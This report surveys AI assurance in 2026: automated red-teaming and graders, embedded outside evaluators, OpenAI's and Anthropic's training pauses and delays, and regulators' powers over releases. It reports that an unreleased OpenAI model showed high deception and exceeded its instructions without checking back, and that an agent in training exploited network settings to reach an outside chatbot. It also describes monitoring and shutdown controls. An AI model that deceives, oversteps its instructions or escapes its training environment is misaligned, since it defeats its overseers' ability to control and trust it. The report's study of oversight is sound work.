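techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the launch in June of the AI Assurance Consortium, which the government set up and BCS chairs. The consortium is meant to do much of this work. It is to write the code, the skills framework and the map in its first year, so a professional certificate is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The innovation fund's first round was due to open in spring 2026. The whole fund is worth about 1% of the market's annual value. At the prices Canal quoted for unpublished software flaws, it would pay for roughly ten hard cyber benchmarks.

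The government also considered certifying testing methods, but decided that the market wasn't ready. One reason for caution was that approval under a comparable scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average, far longer than the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship models. A certificate for people should stay current for longer, because a qualified auditor can learn a new method without waiting for a new certificate.

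### What automation adds

AI systems can already write test questions, attack models and grade the answers. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 8,000 attempts on each Claude model in its coding tests. At five minutes per attempt, a person would need about four months of full-time work to make that many attempts on one model.

Grading is less reliable. Even the best automated judge in Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison graded only 81% of replies to jailbreaks correctly. Suppose the bank's assistant got 10 of 500 fee questions wrong, and the bank used a grader that was 81% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers. The grader would flag about 8 of the 10 errors, along with 93 correct answers. Staff would read 101 answers instead of 500, but they would miss two errors. The bank could probably do better, because fee questions have an answer key, which makes them easier to grade than jailbreaks.

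The errors that a grader misses may not be random. If the grader learned from much of the same text as the assistant, it may hold the same false beliefs, such as an old limit on tax-free savings. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong. A grader that misses 19% of errors, whatever their cause, would let through

2% × 0.19 ≈ 0.4% of all answers

If half of the errors come from beliefs that the grader shares, it misses all of those and 19% of the rest:

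2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19) ≈ 1.2%

The undetected errors triple, although the grader is as good as before on everything else. A model that writes the tests can have the same weakness, because it is unlikely to test for a problem it can't detect. Using models from several companies, as Franco did, reduces the overlap but may not remove it. Measuring the overlap requires answers that people have checked against an outside source, such as the bank's current fee list.

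### Evaluators inside the company

Outside assurers also need access to what they assess. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading AI company to give teams of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). This would be much deeper access than a few days with a finished model. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

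Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but one of the models in the attack was never due for release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

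Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". One objection is that an auditor who receives a million documents can get no more done than one who receives none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. But auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks may find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The conversations that make an audit informative also make the auditor less detached. Rotating the staff and embedding several organisations could help, but the new auditors would have to start again without knowing the company.

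They also disagree with Anthropic about redaction. Under Amodei's terms, evaluators may publish their findings, but Anthropic can remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo said that a company that reserves this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a report shouldn't publish a working method for getting a model to help with a pathogen. The problem is that the company decides which information qualifies. At OpenAI, METR marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

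More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to protect evaluators' independence. Under its terms, an AI company may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator must keep full editorial control and publish its methods and what kind of access it had.

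The Forum also wrote AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator assesses a company he co-founded, where his sister still works. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

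The example shows what the rules might allow, not that anyone has done it. Bak-Coleman also warns that the hope of future access can influence an evaluation, a concern that METR raised about its own report on OpenAI. A conflict-of-interest policy can't solve that problem as long as the company decides which evaluators get access again.

### Access and evidence

Full independence and staff-level access do not establish anything by themselves, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. To turn access into evidence, an evaluator needs a specific claim and a test that the claim could fail.

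For example, a company might claim that it monitors all internal use of its newest model. Reading the monitoring policy would show only what the company intends. An evaluator could instead choose 100 internal sessions at random and check whether the monitor recorded each one. Even if it recorded all 100, up to about 3% of sessions could still go unmonitored, by the rule of three. The evaluator could also perform a harmless forbidden action, without warning the staff on duty, and time the response. Both tests require permissions that a visitor with documents and an API account wouldn't have, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators, provided they use those permissions.

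Some tests need less trust between developer and evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model's inner workings. This could stop a developer from training on a private test, but it wouldn't show how the company's staff respond to an alarm.

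OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

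If testing can't go faster, a company can release more slowly. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Test results stopped this launch, and the delay was modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, and it confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

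OpenAI also paused training twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first pause, which followed the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced this pause in August, its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and applied to training and evaluation of its most capable models. An agent practising web searches had found a flaw in the training environment's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

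日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new safety measures, reports that the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A central control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though that doesn't include the time it takes to decide to give the order. OpenAI has also made the stop automatic if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

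OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment tests, filters and monitoring |
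| External deployment | The public and other companies | Alignment tests, filters and investigation of misuse |

The second review partly addresses Hobbhahn's objection that testing before public release comes too late. When staff use a model, it has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so a harmful model could do a great deal of damage before its public release. Internal use also serves as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model exposed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

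An internal safety group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

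### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the exact terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds them hopelessly inadequate. The 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research and doesn't require anyone to test the model in that time. It includes only 10 business days, half of the 20 in the EU Code.

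*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much each measure would slow AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its results aren't independent confirmation. The figures for waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them throughout the transition to far more capable AI.

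| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

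Lifland's figures are medians, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The first figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Similarly, the waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates measure when dangerous abilities arrive, not how much time assurers gain. Suppose evidence about a model arrives 21 days after release and the model stays in use for 75 days. Users then have the evidence for 72% of the time it is in use. If a delay to its successor keeps it in use for another 42 days, the share rises to 82%. The bank would get more use out of each test even if the delay hardly changed when any dangerous capability arrived. But someone worried about losing control of a much more powerful system would gain almost nothing from two or three days.

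### Arguments against delay

Delay and extra safeguards both cost money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers. A model also earns nothing and helps nobody until it is released. Amodei, who favours slowing down, acknowledges this drawback in personal terms, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

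Delaying a release may also delay security improvements for deployers. Gray Swan's benchmark suggests that a bank that had to wait for Fable 5.1 would have stayed more exposed to prompt injection. However, Franco's results suggest the bank would also have avoided a model that users could persuade more easily.

The competition argument is harder to answer, because a company that waits alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, and did not announce its own delay until November.

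Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland instead thinks the United States should pause soon and try to negotiate an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, even though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

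### Who can require a test or stop a release

In December 2026, the European Union has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models, and even it doesn't approve them before release.

| Authority | What it can require | Power over a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, access for its own evaluations, and measures to reduce risk | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
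| California | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and notice of critical incidents | No approval process | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Similar published plans and incident reports | No approval process | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Congress | Nothing yet | Three proposals would let the government block dangerous models | Not law |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so testers don't need the provider's invitation. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the Act covers. The Commission's main weakness is timing, because if it opens an evaluation after a launch and takes three months,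 many customers may already have moved to the next version.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. The bank could learn from this disclosure that nobody independent had tested its model, which is useful, but it would still have no independent test results.

The three federal proposals would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

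Both companies have asked for some of this. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and a government power to block both releases and internal use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to run evaluations before deployment. Lifland supports a power to block, but warns that officials would have to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Amodei also wants federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

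The US government has influenced releases without any of these laws. In June, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) also describes the government taking Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month. Informal pressure can work faster than a statute, but it gives deployers no published test to prepare for and no date for a model's return. A bank whose assistant ran on one of those models would have needed a fallback it had already tested.
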